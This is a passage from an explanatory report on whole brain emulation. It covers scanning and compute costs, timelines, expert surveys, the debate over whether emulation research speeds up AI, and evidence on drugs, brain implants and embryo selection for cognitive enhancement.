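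The bigger difficulty is recording what neurons do. The best optical methods can record about 1 million neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million readings a second. Recording every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would take about 17 trillion readings a second, 860,000 times as many. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, recording capacity has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that rate, closing the gap would take 85 years. Zanichelli and colleagues report faster growth since 2008, about a hundredfold in 17 years, but even at that pace, closing the gap would take 50 years for a human brain and 24 for a mouse brain.

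Schons's dates therefore depend on working out how neurons behave from a dead brain's structure and chemistry, an approach he calls speculative. Zanichelli and colleagues add that nobody knows which biological details an emulation must include. They also say the field has no agreed test of whether an emulation is faithful, so if a team announced success, others would have no accepted way to confirm it.

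These dates also assume that someone funds the project. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* puts world funding for basic neuroscience at about $0.5 billion a year. A $20 billion human project would use all of that funding for 40 years. A government that decided it was in a race could spend that much in a few years, so the dates depend partly on political decisions.

### What scanning a human brain would take

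The most detailed cost estimate is in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo by djbinder, a user of the forum LessWrong. It draws heavily on Zanichelli and colleagues, and the author used an AI model for many of the calculations.

djbinder estimates that imaging a mouse brain with electron microscopes would take about 80 microscope-years, for example 20 machines running for four years. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so it would take 190,000 microscope-years and cost around $100 billion. Expanding the tissue and using light microscopes is slower at present. The best published method images a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours, so a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years.

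Some existing light microscopes collect images 56 times as fast, but not yet sharply enough to trace every connection. Nobody has yet built an instrument that combines this speed with the sharper method. Such an instrument would cut the total to about 16,000 microscope-years and the cost to about $4 billion, which many governments could afford.

Checking the images would once have ruled out mapping a whole human brain, and software will have to do nearly all of that work. In a cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent over 3.5 hours correcting the reconstruction of each neuron. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or the full-time work of 150 million people for a year.

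### What an emulation would cost to run

The cost of an hour of an emulation's thought is

*C* = *N* × *p* / *s*

where *N* is the number of chips, *p* the hourly price of one chip and *s* the emulation's speed relative to a human. The memo's central estimate is 20,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor, at $2 an hour each. At human speed, an hour of thought costs $40,000. At five times human speed it costs $8,000. A senior office worker costs about $200 an hour, so the emulation is between 40 and 200 times as expensive.

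The number of chips needed depends on how the program handles the brain's 170 trillion connections. A simple program that updates every connection 10,000 times a second would need between 400,000 and a million chips. But neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second, so a better program updates a connection only when a signal reaches it. The number of chips then depends mainly on memory, because they must store the state of every connection. Storing these states takes about 2 petabytes, or 25,000 chips with 80 gigabytes each, which djbinder rounds down to 20,000.

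| Assumption | Chips | Speed | Cost per hour of thought | Multiple of a $200 wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every connection updated at every step | 1,000,000 | 1 | $2,000,000 | 10,000 |
| High estimate with the better program | 40,000 | 1 | $80,000 | 400 |
| Central estimate | 20,000 | 1 | $40,000 | 200 |
| Central estimate, top speed | 20,000 | 5 | $8,000 | 40 |
| Low estimate with the better program | 10,000 | 1 | $20,000 | 100 |
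| Only the brain's useful computation | 15 | 1 | $30 | 0.15 |

The last row uses an estimate by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith, cited by djbinder, that 10¹⁵ operations a second might be enough to match the brain's cognitive work. That would take about 15 chips if memory did not require more. To get the computation that low, developers would have to train a smaller network to imitate the full emulation, and nobody knows whether the smaller network would still behave like the person after a month. The amount of biological detail a model needs therefore matters far more than speed or the price of chips. It accounts for a factor of more than 60,000 between the top and bottom rows, compared with a factor of five for speed.

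Schons also estimates 20,000 chips for a human brain, but the match is a coincidence and does not confirm the memo's figure. He assumes the simplest possible neuron model, whereas djbinder starts with a much more detailed one and saves computation elsewhere.

Communication between chips limits the model's speed. The model advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and every chip must finish one step before the next begins. At five times human speed, the chips have 20 microseconds for each step and need about 11 for the neurons alone. At ten times human speed, they have only 10 microseconds, which is too few. Hanson's upload, running 260 times faster than a person, would have less than half a microsecond per step, but a message takes about one microsecond to travel from one chip to another and back. Purpose-built hardware might overcome this limit, but ordinary data centres would not produce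 the very fast minds that some of the strategic arguments depend on.

The price comparison with human workers is weaker because it uses today's chips. If the cost of running an emulation halved every two years, $40,000 would fall to about $20 by 2048, around Schons's date. If it halved every four years, it would fall to about $900. An emulation that arrived in the late 2040s could therefore cost less than a human worker or several times more. In the question *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated* on the public forecasting site Metaculus, 41 forecasters put the cost of an hour of subjective time at about $5,300, with a range from $90 to $236,000. The wide range is reasonable because they were forecasting the price at the time of the first success, whenever that comes.

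Cheaper chips would not help emulations compete with AI, because they would make AI cheaper too. The 20,000 chips that run one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

At today's prices, renting 20,000 chips for a year would cost about $350 million, well within the $1 billion limit in Sandberg's model. If djbinder has chosen the right level of detail, the computing requirement for a single emulation has already been met, and the remaining obstacles are scanning and neuroscience. Sandberg expected the least warning if neuroscience was the last requirement to be met.

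### Learning over hours and days

All these running costs are for a program that nobody can write yet. Neuroscientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds to a signal within milliseconds. They know much less about how connections strengthen or weaken over minutes and hours, and even less about how the brain grows and removes connections over days and weeks. Most current models keep the connections fixed. A human emulation built that way might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but could not form a lasting memory.

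The missing rules for how connections between neurons change are hard to measure because the microscopes that can see individual connections destroy the tissue, so researchers cannot watch the same connection change. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, djbinder suggests growing neurons in dishes for one to three months, stimulating them, and then preserving and examining them at set times. A million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and 100 million would cost between $5 billion and $10 billion. Ten billion could cost $1 trillion. Nobody knows how many measurements are needed, and this is the largest uncertainty in the cost of the first emulation. It might be a one-time cost, though, because people probably differ more in their wiring than in the rules by which it changes.

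Small errors in the rules could matter a lot. Antidepressants change how people process emotions, and sedatives such as benzodiazepines make it harder to form new memories, although both leave the brain's wiring largely unchanged. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might be recognizable but behave like someone on a strong drug. It could also pass a short test and go wrong a week later, so regulators have good reason not to accept a brief demonstration as proof of safety.

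### What experts expect

Surveys can draw on more opinions than a model with one author, but the available ones cover related questions rather than when brain emulation will arrive. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. Most were researchers on digital minds, AI specialists, philosophers or social scientists, and seven were professional forecasters. They were asked about computers capable of subjective experience, with at least roughly a human's capacity to be benefited or harmed. The median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that such a computer would exist by 2030, 40 percent by 2040 and 50 percent by 2050.

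Those figures are not forecasts of when emulation will arrive. Respondents thought a brain simulation was the kind of computer most likely to be capable of experience in principle, at 88 percent, but gave a median chance of only 15 percent that one would be the first conscious computer, compared with 50 percent for machine-learning systems. These answers are consistent with expecting conscious chatbots in 2035 and emulation in 2060.

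The result also depends on whom the survey reached. For 2040, the median estimate was about 50 percent among digital-minds researchers and AI specialists, 35 percent among philosophers and other academics, and 15 percent among the professional forecasters. The last figure is shaky because it comes from only seven forecasters, but the gap is large. Caviola and Saad warn that people who consider digital minds likely or important were probably more willing to take part.

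This problem is worse in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of people who work on preserving people after death in the hope of reviving them later. The researchers invited 46 practitioners, found through their own contacts and a conference, and 22 replied between April and June 2025. On average, they gave a 62 percent chance that emulation would ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025. The researchers told them to assume that preservation organizations survive and that technology advances as far as it can. One successful revival, however far in the future, would be enough.

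Several of the survey's authors run or work for preservation organizations. The 24 people who did not reply could also have changed the result. If they would have averaged 30 percent, the average for all 46 would be 45 percent. Even a perfect sample of the field would mostly reflect optimism about revival, because people who doubt that it is possible seldom work in preservation. The respondents' answers are more informative about preservation itself. Of the 21 who chose a standard answer, 17 agreed that long-term memories lie mainly in the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections, which scanners capture best.

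### Whether AI comes first

The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All of the update's authors now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. That is about twenty years before Schons's optimistic date for human emulation.

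Other forecasters expect AI to take longer. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) asked when AI would beat nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050, assuming it happens this century. That is close to Schons's date for brain emulation, but the institute set a very demanding milestone and polled its panel in April and May, before much of the year's progress. Schons also thinks his date could slip by decades. AI is therefore very likely to arrive before brain emulation. Most of Caviola and Saad's respondents likewise thought that the first conscious computers would be AI systems rather than brain emulations.

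Early AGI could nevertheless bring emulation forward. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, djbinder estimates how long the remaining physical work would take if superintelligent AI handled everything else. Experiments on how neurons learn would take 3 to 12 months, tests on mice 2 to 4 months, and the human scan another 2 to 4 months, for a total of 7 to 20 months if done one after another. The estimate assumes spending of around $10 billion and few failures, and elsewhere in the memo djbinder allows for several years.

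Schons doubts that AI will shorten the work so much, because it involves dozens of interdependent steps, skills that take years of laboratory practice, and chemical processes that computers cannot speed up. Nobody has tested either view. His objection is strong against the AI of early 2026 but weaker against systems that could run thousands of laboratory robots and design every experiment. The more serious doubt is whether anyone would spend $10 billion on a human emulation when AI could already do an emulation's work for much less, unless a moratorium held AI back or people wanted to be uploaded for their own sake.

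Schons's timetable would give governments much more warning than djbinder's. Under Schons's, an emulated mouse would appear in the 2030s, a decade or more before the first emulated person. Under djbinder's, the human scan could begin as soon as the mouse tests succeeded, and the first emulated person could follow within four months.

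## Arguments and estimates on whether emulation research makes AI riskier

An emulation would start out with the motives of the person whose brain it copied, whereas nobody can be sure what goals an advanced AI system would have. Some people who worry about AI have therefore hoped that emulation would come first. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes a meeting near Oxford where thirty researchers discussed whether they could speed up emulation enough for it to arrive before advanced AI. The plan could work only if AI did not arrive very soon, extra effort sped up emulation research enough, and that effort did not create new dangers. Earlier discussions had reached no consensus on the last condition, because the neuroscience behind emulation might also help people build AI.

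### Emulation as a platform for building safe AI

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, the researcher Anna Salamon said she did not expect a world of emulations to last. Emulated researchers could design AGI faster than biological ones, so the period would end either in AGI or in a permanent halt to research. She thought that going through this period would probably make a good outcome more likely.

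Salamon's main reason was that fast emulations would give researchers more time to work on safety. Suppose one country is four years ahead of its nearest rival, as the United States was with the atomic bomb, and runs its emulations 1,000 times faster than human brains. Its emulated researchers would have 4,000 years of thinking time before the rival caught up. They could also watch experimental AI programs more closely, because computers would seem slow to them. Human psychology is familiar, so people could plan many of the precautions before the first emulation existed. They might repeatedly test an emulation of one person from the same saved state, then give copies of that person narrow, carefully designed roles, though Salamon recognized that moral objections might rule this out.

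Much of this depends on how fast emulations run. At five times human speed, roughly the limit for ordinary data centres according to djbinder's 2026 memo, a four-year lead would allow 20 years of thinking and a three-month lead would allow 15 months. That would still help, but it would not be enough time to work through nearly every problem. Laboratory experiments would also take as long as they do now.

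In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, djbinder also doubts that emulations would be especially trustworthy. An imperfect emulation might behave as if drunk or insane, and even a perfect one would live in circumstances no human has faced. Researchers can already see more of what happens inside a language model than inside a brain, and they will have spent far more effort on testing AI by the time emulations exist.

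Salamon was least certain that anyone could make emulation come first. Emulation needs better computers, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, all of which would also help people build AI that works like a brain.

### Two dangerous transitions

A central concern in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, as 80,000 Hours summarizes it, is that people who aim for emulation may learn enough about the brain to build neuromorphic AI, which borrows the brain's methods without copying any person. Bostrom considered neuromorphic AI less safe than other AI because it could have much of a human's ability without a human's motives, and its workings might be hard to check.

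Even if emulation research succeeded, emulations might be less capable than the best AI that someone could build, so AI might follow anyway. Humanity would then have to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one.

Developing emulations before AI reduces the total risk only if emulations lower the risk from AI by enough to offset the risk they add. Suppose, using invented numbers, that going straight to AI carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe and that the arrival of emulations carries a 10 percent risk. Developing emulations first is then safer only if it lowers the later risk from AI below about 11 percent, since 0.90 × 0.89 gives about the same 80 percent chance of survival as going straight to AI. If emulations lower the risk from AI to 8 percent, the total risk is 17.2 percent, modestly below 20 percent.

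If the attempt can also fail by producing neuromorphic AI, which carries a 30 percent risk, it must reach emulation at least 78 percent of the time to lower the total risk. Nobody knows the real numbers, but someone can believe that emulations are much safer than AI and still have good reason not to fund research on them.

### Emulations that select better versions of themselves

Emulations might also cause the later transition by changing themselves. Like Shulman's superorganisms, they could experiment on their own copies and keep the ones that did best, in this case on intelligence tests. Salamon warned that edited brains could soon become inhuman.

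Each round of selection could change the copies' values without anyone noticing, because a test of intelligence does not measure kindness. Wiley (2019), in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, reports a similar worry from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who funds work on existential risk. Tallinn thought there might be very capable emulations that were not quite human, and asked what would happen if giving up some humanity brought an advantage.

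The people most willing to experiment with random changes to copies of their own emulated brains might be unsuited to doing so. They would first have to volunteer for a scan that destroyed their brain. They would then have to accept many damaged copies, because most random changes to a brain do harm. Cautious people would tend to drop out at both steps.

Emulations could limit the damage by leaving long gaps between rounds of improvement, so that the improved minds had time to study what had gone wrong. They could also stop after a modest gain and use their greater intelligence to design safe AI. Testing whether a mind has become cleverer also takes time, because it has to attempt hard problems, and this would give others a chance to watch. But one group's patience does little good if a competitor keeps going. The result might be a future with partly ruined values, which could be much better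 than extinction, or worse if the process magnified human cruelty.

### The case against partial brain emulations

All this assumes that somebody completes an emulation. In *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that most of the danger comes earlier. He agrees that a true human emulation would be very valuable, because it might make itself more intelligent and then prevent AI from killing everyone. But he thinks that solving 5 to 95 percent of the problems involved would do harm, and that any given project is far more likely to end up in that range than to finish.

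He uses the term "partial brain emulation" broadly, to cover any model that puts into a computer something that makes human brains powerful. It could be as small as a very accurate long-term model of a single neuron, and it need not speak or think.

Partial models of the brain will come first because its parts differ greatly in how hard they are to measure and model. The parts vary widely in size, depth and how quickly they change, from milliseconds to days. Researchers could skip the partial stage only if they learned nothing useful until late in the project and then learned everything at once, which is not how science usually works.

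AI developers could use these pieces without waiting for the rest. One reader of the essay objected that a sensible project would start with flies and mice, and that an emulated mouse would never take over the world. Benson-Tilsen replied that someone else could make the model of the mouse's cortex (the outer layer of the brain) many times larger and train it like any other AI system. The resulting system would not inherit human motives.

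Emulation researchers would probably use machine learning themselves. Where they cannot measure how neurons change, they can train the model until its overall behaviour looks right. But the rules this training finds may not be the ones a brain uses. Benson-Tilsen imagines an emulation that behaves like a person for 30 seconds and then gradually diverges as its artificial way of learning takes over. Each gap filled this way makes the emulation more capable but gives less reason to trust it. Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome made a similar proposal at the Foresight Institute workshop, suggesting that transformers, the kind of network behind language models, could learn to interpret the brain's structure.

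Benson-Tilsen considers several ways around the problem:

- **Leave learning out.** A model of fast electrical signals alone would not give away how brains learn. It also could not form new ideas or memories, and he thinks a person who functions for only a minute would be about as useful as a language model.
- **Copy without understanding.** A perfect scanner could in theory record every atom in a brain and simulate them all. Any practical project has to simplify, and so has to learn which features of the brain matter.
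- **Keep the work secret.** The project would take many years, and staff who left would take what they knew with them. Even the news that a method worked would help others. A team that could copy a whole brain would also have been able to copy a piece of cortex some time earlier.

These replies are persuasive about the order of events, but it is less clear that AI developers could do much with partial emulations. A company whose artificial neurons already work well might have no use for a precise model of one biological neuron, even if biologists found it very interesting. Benson-Tilsen accepts that partial emulations may be less useful to AI developers than he thinks. He also says that he formed these opinions recently and is far from an expert in neuroscience.

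He allows other exceptions. Research could do good if a model that could not learn turned out to be both easy to build and useful, or if maps of the brain's wiring helped safety more than they helped AI development. It might also be worth racing to finish an emulation if another group had already worked out the brain's most dangerous algorithms but had not yet turned them into a powerful AI, because the project would then have little left to reveal.

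### Flourish and the demand for brain algorithms

Benson-Tilsen's main example of who might use partial results is the company Flourish. According to Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (2026), it has raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion from investors including Jeff Bezos, Lux Capital and GV, the venture arm of Google's parent company. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, and the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon founded it in 2025, and that it has its own neuroscience laboratory. Flourish aims to cut the power that AI models use by more than a factor of ten.

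Flourish's long-term bet is that neuroscientists and AI researchers can find the brain's basic method and use it to build AI that keeps learning, according to Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'*, which summarizes a *Wired* report. Flourish is not trying to upload anyone, but its bet is good evidence that a rich company would use the results of emulation research if they helped. It is not evidence that the brain has a single "core algorithm", or that anyone is close to finding it.

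Flourish also weakens the case against emulation research, because if the company finds the algorithm in its own laboratory, a separate emulation project will have added little to the danger. Benson-Tilsen answers that a second project can still do harm, especially if its researchers are unusually talented and get further than expected.

### What a wiring map would give away

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain algorithms, argued in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023) that connectomics, the part of emulation research that maps neurons and their connections, would make AI safer. He believes the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm. A map of an adult's cortex mainly records what that algorithm has already learned, much as the numbers in a trained AI model reveal little about how its makers trained it. Scientists have also studied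 small pieces of cortex intensively for decades, so AI developers would learn little from a map of the whole that they could not find out already.

In an exchange with Benson-Tilsen below the essay, Byrnes describes the parts of the brain that produce innate drives as a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, each with its own job, such as tracking loneliness. Laboratories carefully characterize about ten of these groups a year, so 3,000 would take 300 years at that rate. A complete wiring map could show which groups to study first, and what researchers learned about compassion might help them design AI that has something like it. AI companies mostly ignore such questions because they can make systems more capable without answering them.

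Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen disagree less than they seem to. Byrnes largely accepts the essay's conclusion about projects that aim at a complete human emulation. Benson-Tilsen accepts that a brain map alone would not produce such an emulation and is unsure whether the map would speed up AI. He thinks Byrnes's view gets some support from MICrONS, a detailed mouse cortex dataset that already exists, but adds that human cortex might differ enough to offer new ideas.

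Benson-Tilsen and Byrnes disagree about how far to trust such arguments. Benson-Tilsen says AI safety researchers have often accepted a little acceleration in return for a large gain in safety, with bad results, and that funders could not tell the good projects from the bad. He compares the choice to a used-car lot that probably has a bargain, but where no buyer can tell which car it is. Byrnes replies that a bad record is a reason to examine each argument more closely, not to reject them all. Byrnes's position is stronger, provided that somebody examines the arguments before the money is spent. His distinction between what a brain has learned and how it learns is specific enough for other neuroscientists to check.

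Wiley reports that Randal Koene, the neuroscientist who founded the emulation group Carboncopies, had raised the possibility that emulation research might reveal the key to superintelligent AI. After discussing it, Koene and Anders Sandberg concluded that this need not happen. Wiley adds that a project can copy neurons without discovering the algorithms they carry out together.

Byrnes thinks copying a brain this way is hopeless. He says even the fastest modern computer could not run the 1972 video game *Pong* in real time by simulating every transistor, so engineers have to understand a machine's logic before they can emulate it. If he is right, emulation researchers will have to discover the brain's algorithms. That would strengthen Benson-Tilsen's case against full emulation, so the two defences cannot simply be combined.

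djbinder estimates that about 20,000 present-day chips could run a fairly detailed model of every neuron at human speed, so the comparison with *Pong* is not decisive. But that model would still need the rules by which connections between neurons change, which are probably what an AI developer would most want. Koene and Sandberg's defence is strongest for scanning and weakest for functionalization.

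### The estimate that $100 million speeds AI up by a day

The memo by djbinder tries to put a number on the harm. It asks how much sooner AGI would arrive if someone spent $100 million on emulation research beforehand. The calculation is

*A* = *N* × *S* / *R*

where *A* is the acceleration in years, *N* the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, *S* the money spent and *R* the world's annual spending on neuroscience relevant to AI. The time left until AGI cancels out. If AGI is *T* years away, neuroscience will contribute *N* × *T* years of progress and cost *R* × *T* dollars, so each dollar buys *N*/*R* years however long *T* is.

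| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of relevant annual spending | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Acceleration | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The central estimate of 3 percent is based partly on history. The idea of a neural network came from biology, which also less directly inspired the convolutional networks that made computers good at recognizing images. Neuroscience contributed nothing to transformers and most other recent advances. Counting generously, djbinder puts neuroscience's contribution at 20 percent over the whole history of AI, 5 percent over the past 15 years and almost nothing over the past five. Sussillo (2026), in *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?*, likewise describes the two fields as having diverged.

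Spending also suggests that neuroscience contributes little to AI progress. The world spends $100 billion to $200 billion a year on AI research and $2 billion to $4 billion on neuroscience that deals with computation. If neuroscience deserved much more than about 2 percent of the credit for AI progress, AI companies would be missing a large opportunity. The high estimate allows for an unexpected discovery about the brain. A 20 percent chance per decade of a discovery that saves five years of AI research would save an average of one year per decade.

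Some of the calculation's weaknesses hardly matter. For example, the memo elsewhere puts world spending on basic neuroscience at only $0.5 billion a year, which would raise the central result to about two days. A more important weakness is that the calculation treats emulation research as average neuroscience, although most neuroscientists are not trying to put a working brain into a computer. If a dollar spent on that goal is ten times as likely to help AI as a dollar spent on average neuroscience, the estimate for $100 million rises to eight days.

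An average also hides rare, large effects. Suppose the right discovery would bring AGI forward by five years. If $100 million in funding raises the chance of making that discovery in time by one percentage point, the expected acceleration is 18 days. If it raises the chance by ten points, the expected acceleration is six months. Nobody has evidence for either figure, but the estimate depends much more on that increase in probability than on the size of neuroscience budgets.

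Neuroscience's small contribution to AI so far is also weak evidence about what a successful project would do. Benson-Tilsen attributes it to the field's limited progress, which has left AI developers little to use. He is warning about a project that comes close to a true emulation, whereas djbinder averages over spending that mostly produces little. Both could be right. A typical $100 million grant might barely affect AI, while a $10 billion programme that worked out how neurons learn might advance it by far more than the 77 days the formula gives.

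Losing even one day of preparation may matter, because djbinder's estimate of the benefit is also tiny. In the memo, djbinder calculates that the same $100 million would lower existential risk by about three in a million, nearly all of it in a scenario where governments have halted AI development. Losing 0.8 days of preparation would cancel that benefit if a full year of preparation lowered the risk by about 0.14 percentage points. Many people who worry about AI would put the value of an extra year much higher, so on the memo's numbers they should conclude that the research does slightly more harm than good.

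### How faster AI progress changes the argument

If AI overtakes human researchers within a few years, there is no hope that emulations will come first unless governments halt AI. The danger that emulation research will speed up AI also shrinks. Even Byrnes, who wants connectomics to start now, imagines a basic human connectome in about 2040 or 2050, long after the AI it might have accelerated. Companies that are already improving their systems quickly also have less need for insights from the brain.

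The reader who suggested starting with flies and mice similarly objected that if governments ban AI research, nobody can use the results, and if they don't, the companies will build superintelligence anyway. Benson-Tilsen replied that the plan to rescue humanity with an emulation assumes that brains can do something important that AI cannot. If that is true, a computer model of that ability would be valuable to AI developers. If it is false, the emulation would be too weak to help. Even if it had better motives than the AI, it could not control a system much more capable than itself.

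He also thinks emulation research would weaken a ban. People can work on new AI ideas with little equipment, so inspectors would struggle to enforce a ban on them, and brain research could supply such ideas legally. By the time of a ban, AI tools would be better at finding patterns in brain scans, and companies would still have the chips they had bought earlier to run whatever the researchers found. A halt to AI is therefore the only situation in which emulations could plausibly come first, and also the one in which partial brain emulations could do the most damage. Governments that allowed emulation research during a halt would have to control who received its data and models long before anyone had emulated a person.

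## Trials and demonstrations: what enhancement and emulation can do now

The danger of a partial brain emulation depends on what people can do with it, and so far the only whole-brain models researchers can test are of small animals. Enhancement is easier to measure, because researchers can compare a drug with a placebo or count the words an implant decodes. So far, enhancement has greatly helped some patients but has done little for healthy people.

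### Stimulants in healthy adults

Doctors prescribe methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) and dextroamphetamine for attention disorders, and modafinil for narcolepsy, which makes people fall asleep during the day. Some healthy students and employees take these drugs to work better. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 studies that compared the drugs with a placebo in healthy adults who were not sleep-deprived. Each effect is the difference between average scores on the drug and on placebo, divided by the spread of scores. On this scale, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

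| Drug | Studies | Overall effect | Largest effect on one ability | Where the overall effect would move an average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 | 0.43 (recall) | 58th percentile |
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 | 0.28 (updating memory) | 55th percentile |
| Dextroamphetamine | 10 | none found | none found | 50th percentile |

An effect of 0.21 would equal about 3 points on an IQ test, although most of these tests measured narrower abilities and the benefit presumably ends when the drug wears off. Even these figures may be too high, because when a study had tried several doses or difficulty levels, Roberts and colleagues used the highest dose and the hardest task. They also had to leave out 22 papers that did not report the necessary statistics. If researchers report disappointing results less fully, the true effects are smaller.

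Laboratory tests of memory and attention also differ from most paid work. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) used a harder problem. Participants had to choose the most valuable combination of items within a knapsack's weight limit, given each item's weight and value. Taking the items with the most value per unit of weight often gives a good answer but not the best one, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly as items are added.

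Forty adults aged 18 to 35 each attended four sessions at least a week apart. They took one treatment per session, each of the three drugs once and a placebo once, in varying order, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which. In each session, they had two attempts at each of eight problems.

Participants found the best combination about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change that. But the combinations they chose on the drugs were slightly less valuable on average, even though they worked harder. On methylphenidate, people spent almost as long on the easiest problems as on the hardest ones after a placebo. They also moved more items in and out of the knapsack, but each move added less value. Their first full knapsack had less in common with the best solution, which Bowman and colleagues took as a sign that they were searching less systematically.

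The drugs also seemed to reverse people's rankings. Those who gained the most value per move on the placebo tended to fall below average on each drug, and those who gained the least tended to rise above it. The correlation between people's results on the placebo and on the drug was −0.43 for methylphenidate, −0.55 for modafinil and −0.21 for dextroamphetamine. Chance variation between sessions would normally weaken a positive correlation without making it negative. But this was one experiment with 40 people and single doses, so the reversal needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

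If the result holds, a government that gave stimulants to its best scientists might make them work longer but think worse. Being ahead would then bring almost no advantage, so there would be little reason to race. But people may still compete over drugs that do not work. Roberts and colleagues note that users believe in these drugs much more than the evidence justifies. A student who thinks her rivals have an advantage may take a pill even if they have none.

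### Implants that restore memory and speech

Doctors sometimes place electrodes deep in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures begin. Researchers have used the same electrodes to test whether stimulation can improve memory. *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory* (Ezzyat et al., 2018) reports a study of 25 patients as they learned lists of words. A computer learned to recognise the brain activity that came before a patient forgot a word, and stimulated the brain when that activity appeared. This raised the chance of later recall by about 15 percent.

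In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Hampson and colleagues (2018) recorded neurons in the hippocampus, which is essential for forming memories, and modelled how those neurons fired when a patient successfully stored an image. They then stimulated the hippocampus in that pattern while the patient studied new images, and memory improved by 35 to 37 percent.

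In a follow-up, Roeder and colleagues (2024) used fixed stimulation patterns meant for particular kinds of image, with less consistent results. Stimulation significantly changed memory in 22.4 percent of the combinations of patient and image type. Memory improved in nearly two-thirds of those cases and worsened in the rest. Nearly all the improvement occurred in patients who had impaired memory and received stimulation on both sides of the brain. This suggests that the device partly repairs a damaged process and may do little for a healthy one. No one in these trials had a healthy brain, and it is hard to justify brain surgery on healthy people to test this.

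Speech implants have had more impressive results. They record from the part of the brain that controls the speech muscles, and software converts the signals into words. *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card et al., 2024) describes an implant of 256 electrodes in a man whom motor neurone disease had left almost unable to speak clearly. The system correctly identified 97.5 percent of his words from a vocabulary of 125,000, at about 32 words a minute.

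*A streaming brain-to-voice neuroprosthesis to restore naturalistic communication* (Littlejohn et al., 2025) reports a system that let a woman who had been unable to speak since a stroke communicate at about 47 words a minute. Its vocabulary was limited to 1,024 words, but it produced sound as she tried to talk, without waiting for the end of the sentence. These devices are life-changing for people who cannot speak, but people who can speak already talk faster without them, at about 150 words a minute in ordinary conversation.

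Participants in those trials tried to speak, but Kunz and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, asked four people with paralysis only to imagine speaking. They decoded up to 74 percent of words correctly from a vocabulary of 125,000. They could also detect some inner speech that participants had not been asked to produce, such as counting shapes on a screen. As a safeguard, they designed a system that stayed off until the user imagined a password, which it recognised more than 98 percent of the time.

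This makes Rafferty's fear of implants that reveal disloyalty slightly more plausible, but the participants had spent many hours helping to train the decoders, and the signals came from a brain area that prepares speech.

### How much embryo selection can add

No trial can yet show how clever children selected as embryos become, because the first of them are still young. Researchers can calculate the expected gain instead:

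gain = *i*(*n*) × *r* × *σ*

Here *n* is the number of embryos, and *i*(*n*) is how many standard deviations above their average the best one is expected to be, which is 0.56 for two embryos and 1.54 for ten. The accuracy *r* is the correlation between the genetic prediction and the actual trait among siblings, and *σ* is the trait's standard deviation among siblings. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points in the general population, so if half of the variance lies between families, *σ* is about 10.6 points.

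The accuracy must be measured within families. Lee and colleagues (2018) studied the genetics of educational attainment in 1.1 million people and produced scores that explained 7 to 10 percent of the differences in cognitive performance between individuals, a correlation of about 0.3. Part of that correlation reflects homes and schools, since parents pass on advantages along with genes, and embryos of the same couple would share those advantages. *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction* (Selzam et al., 2019) found that predictions of cognitive traits were about 60 percent stronger between families than within them. Dividing 0.3 by 1.6 gives a within-family *r* of about 0.2. Companies that sell embryo tests advertise better predictors, so the table also shows an *r* of 0.4.

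| Embryos | *i*(*n*) | IQ gain if *r* = 0.2 | IQ gain if *r* = 0.4 | Shulman and Bostrom's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.3 | 6.5 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 18.8 |

The last column comes from *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014). The paper assumes that the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.71. It presents the results as maximum gains. With an *r* of 0.2, parents would gain less than a third as much.

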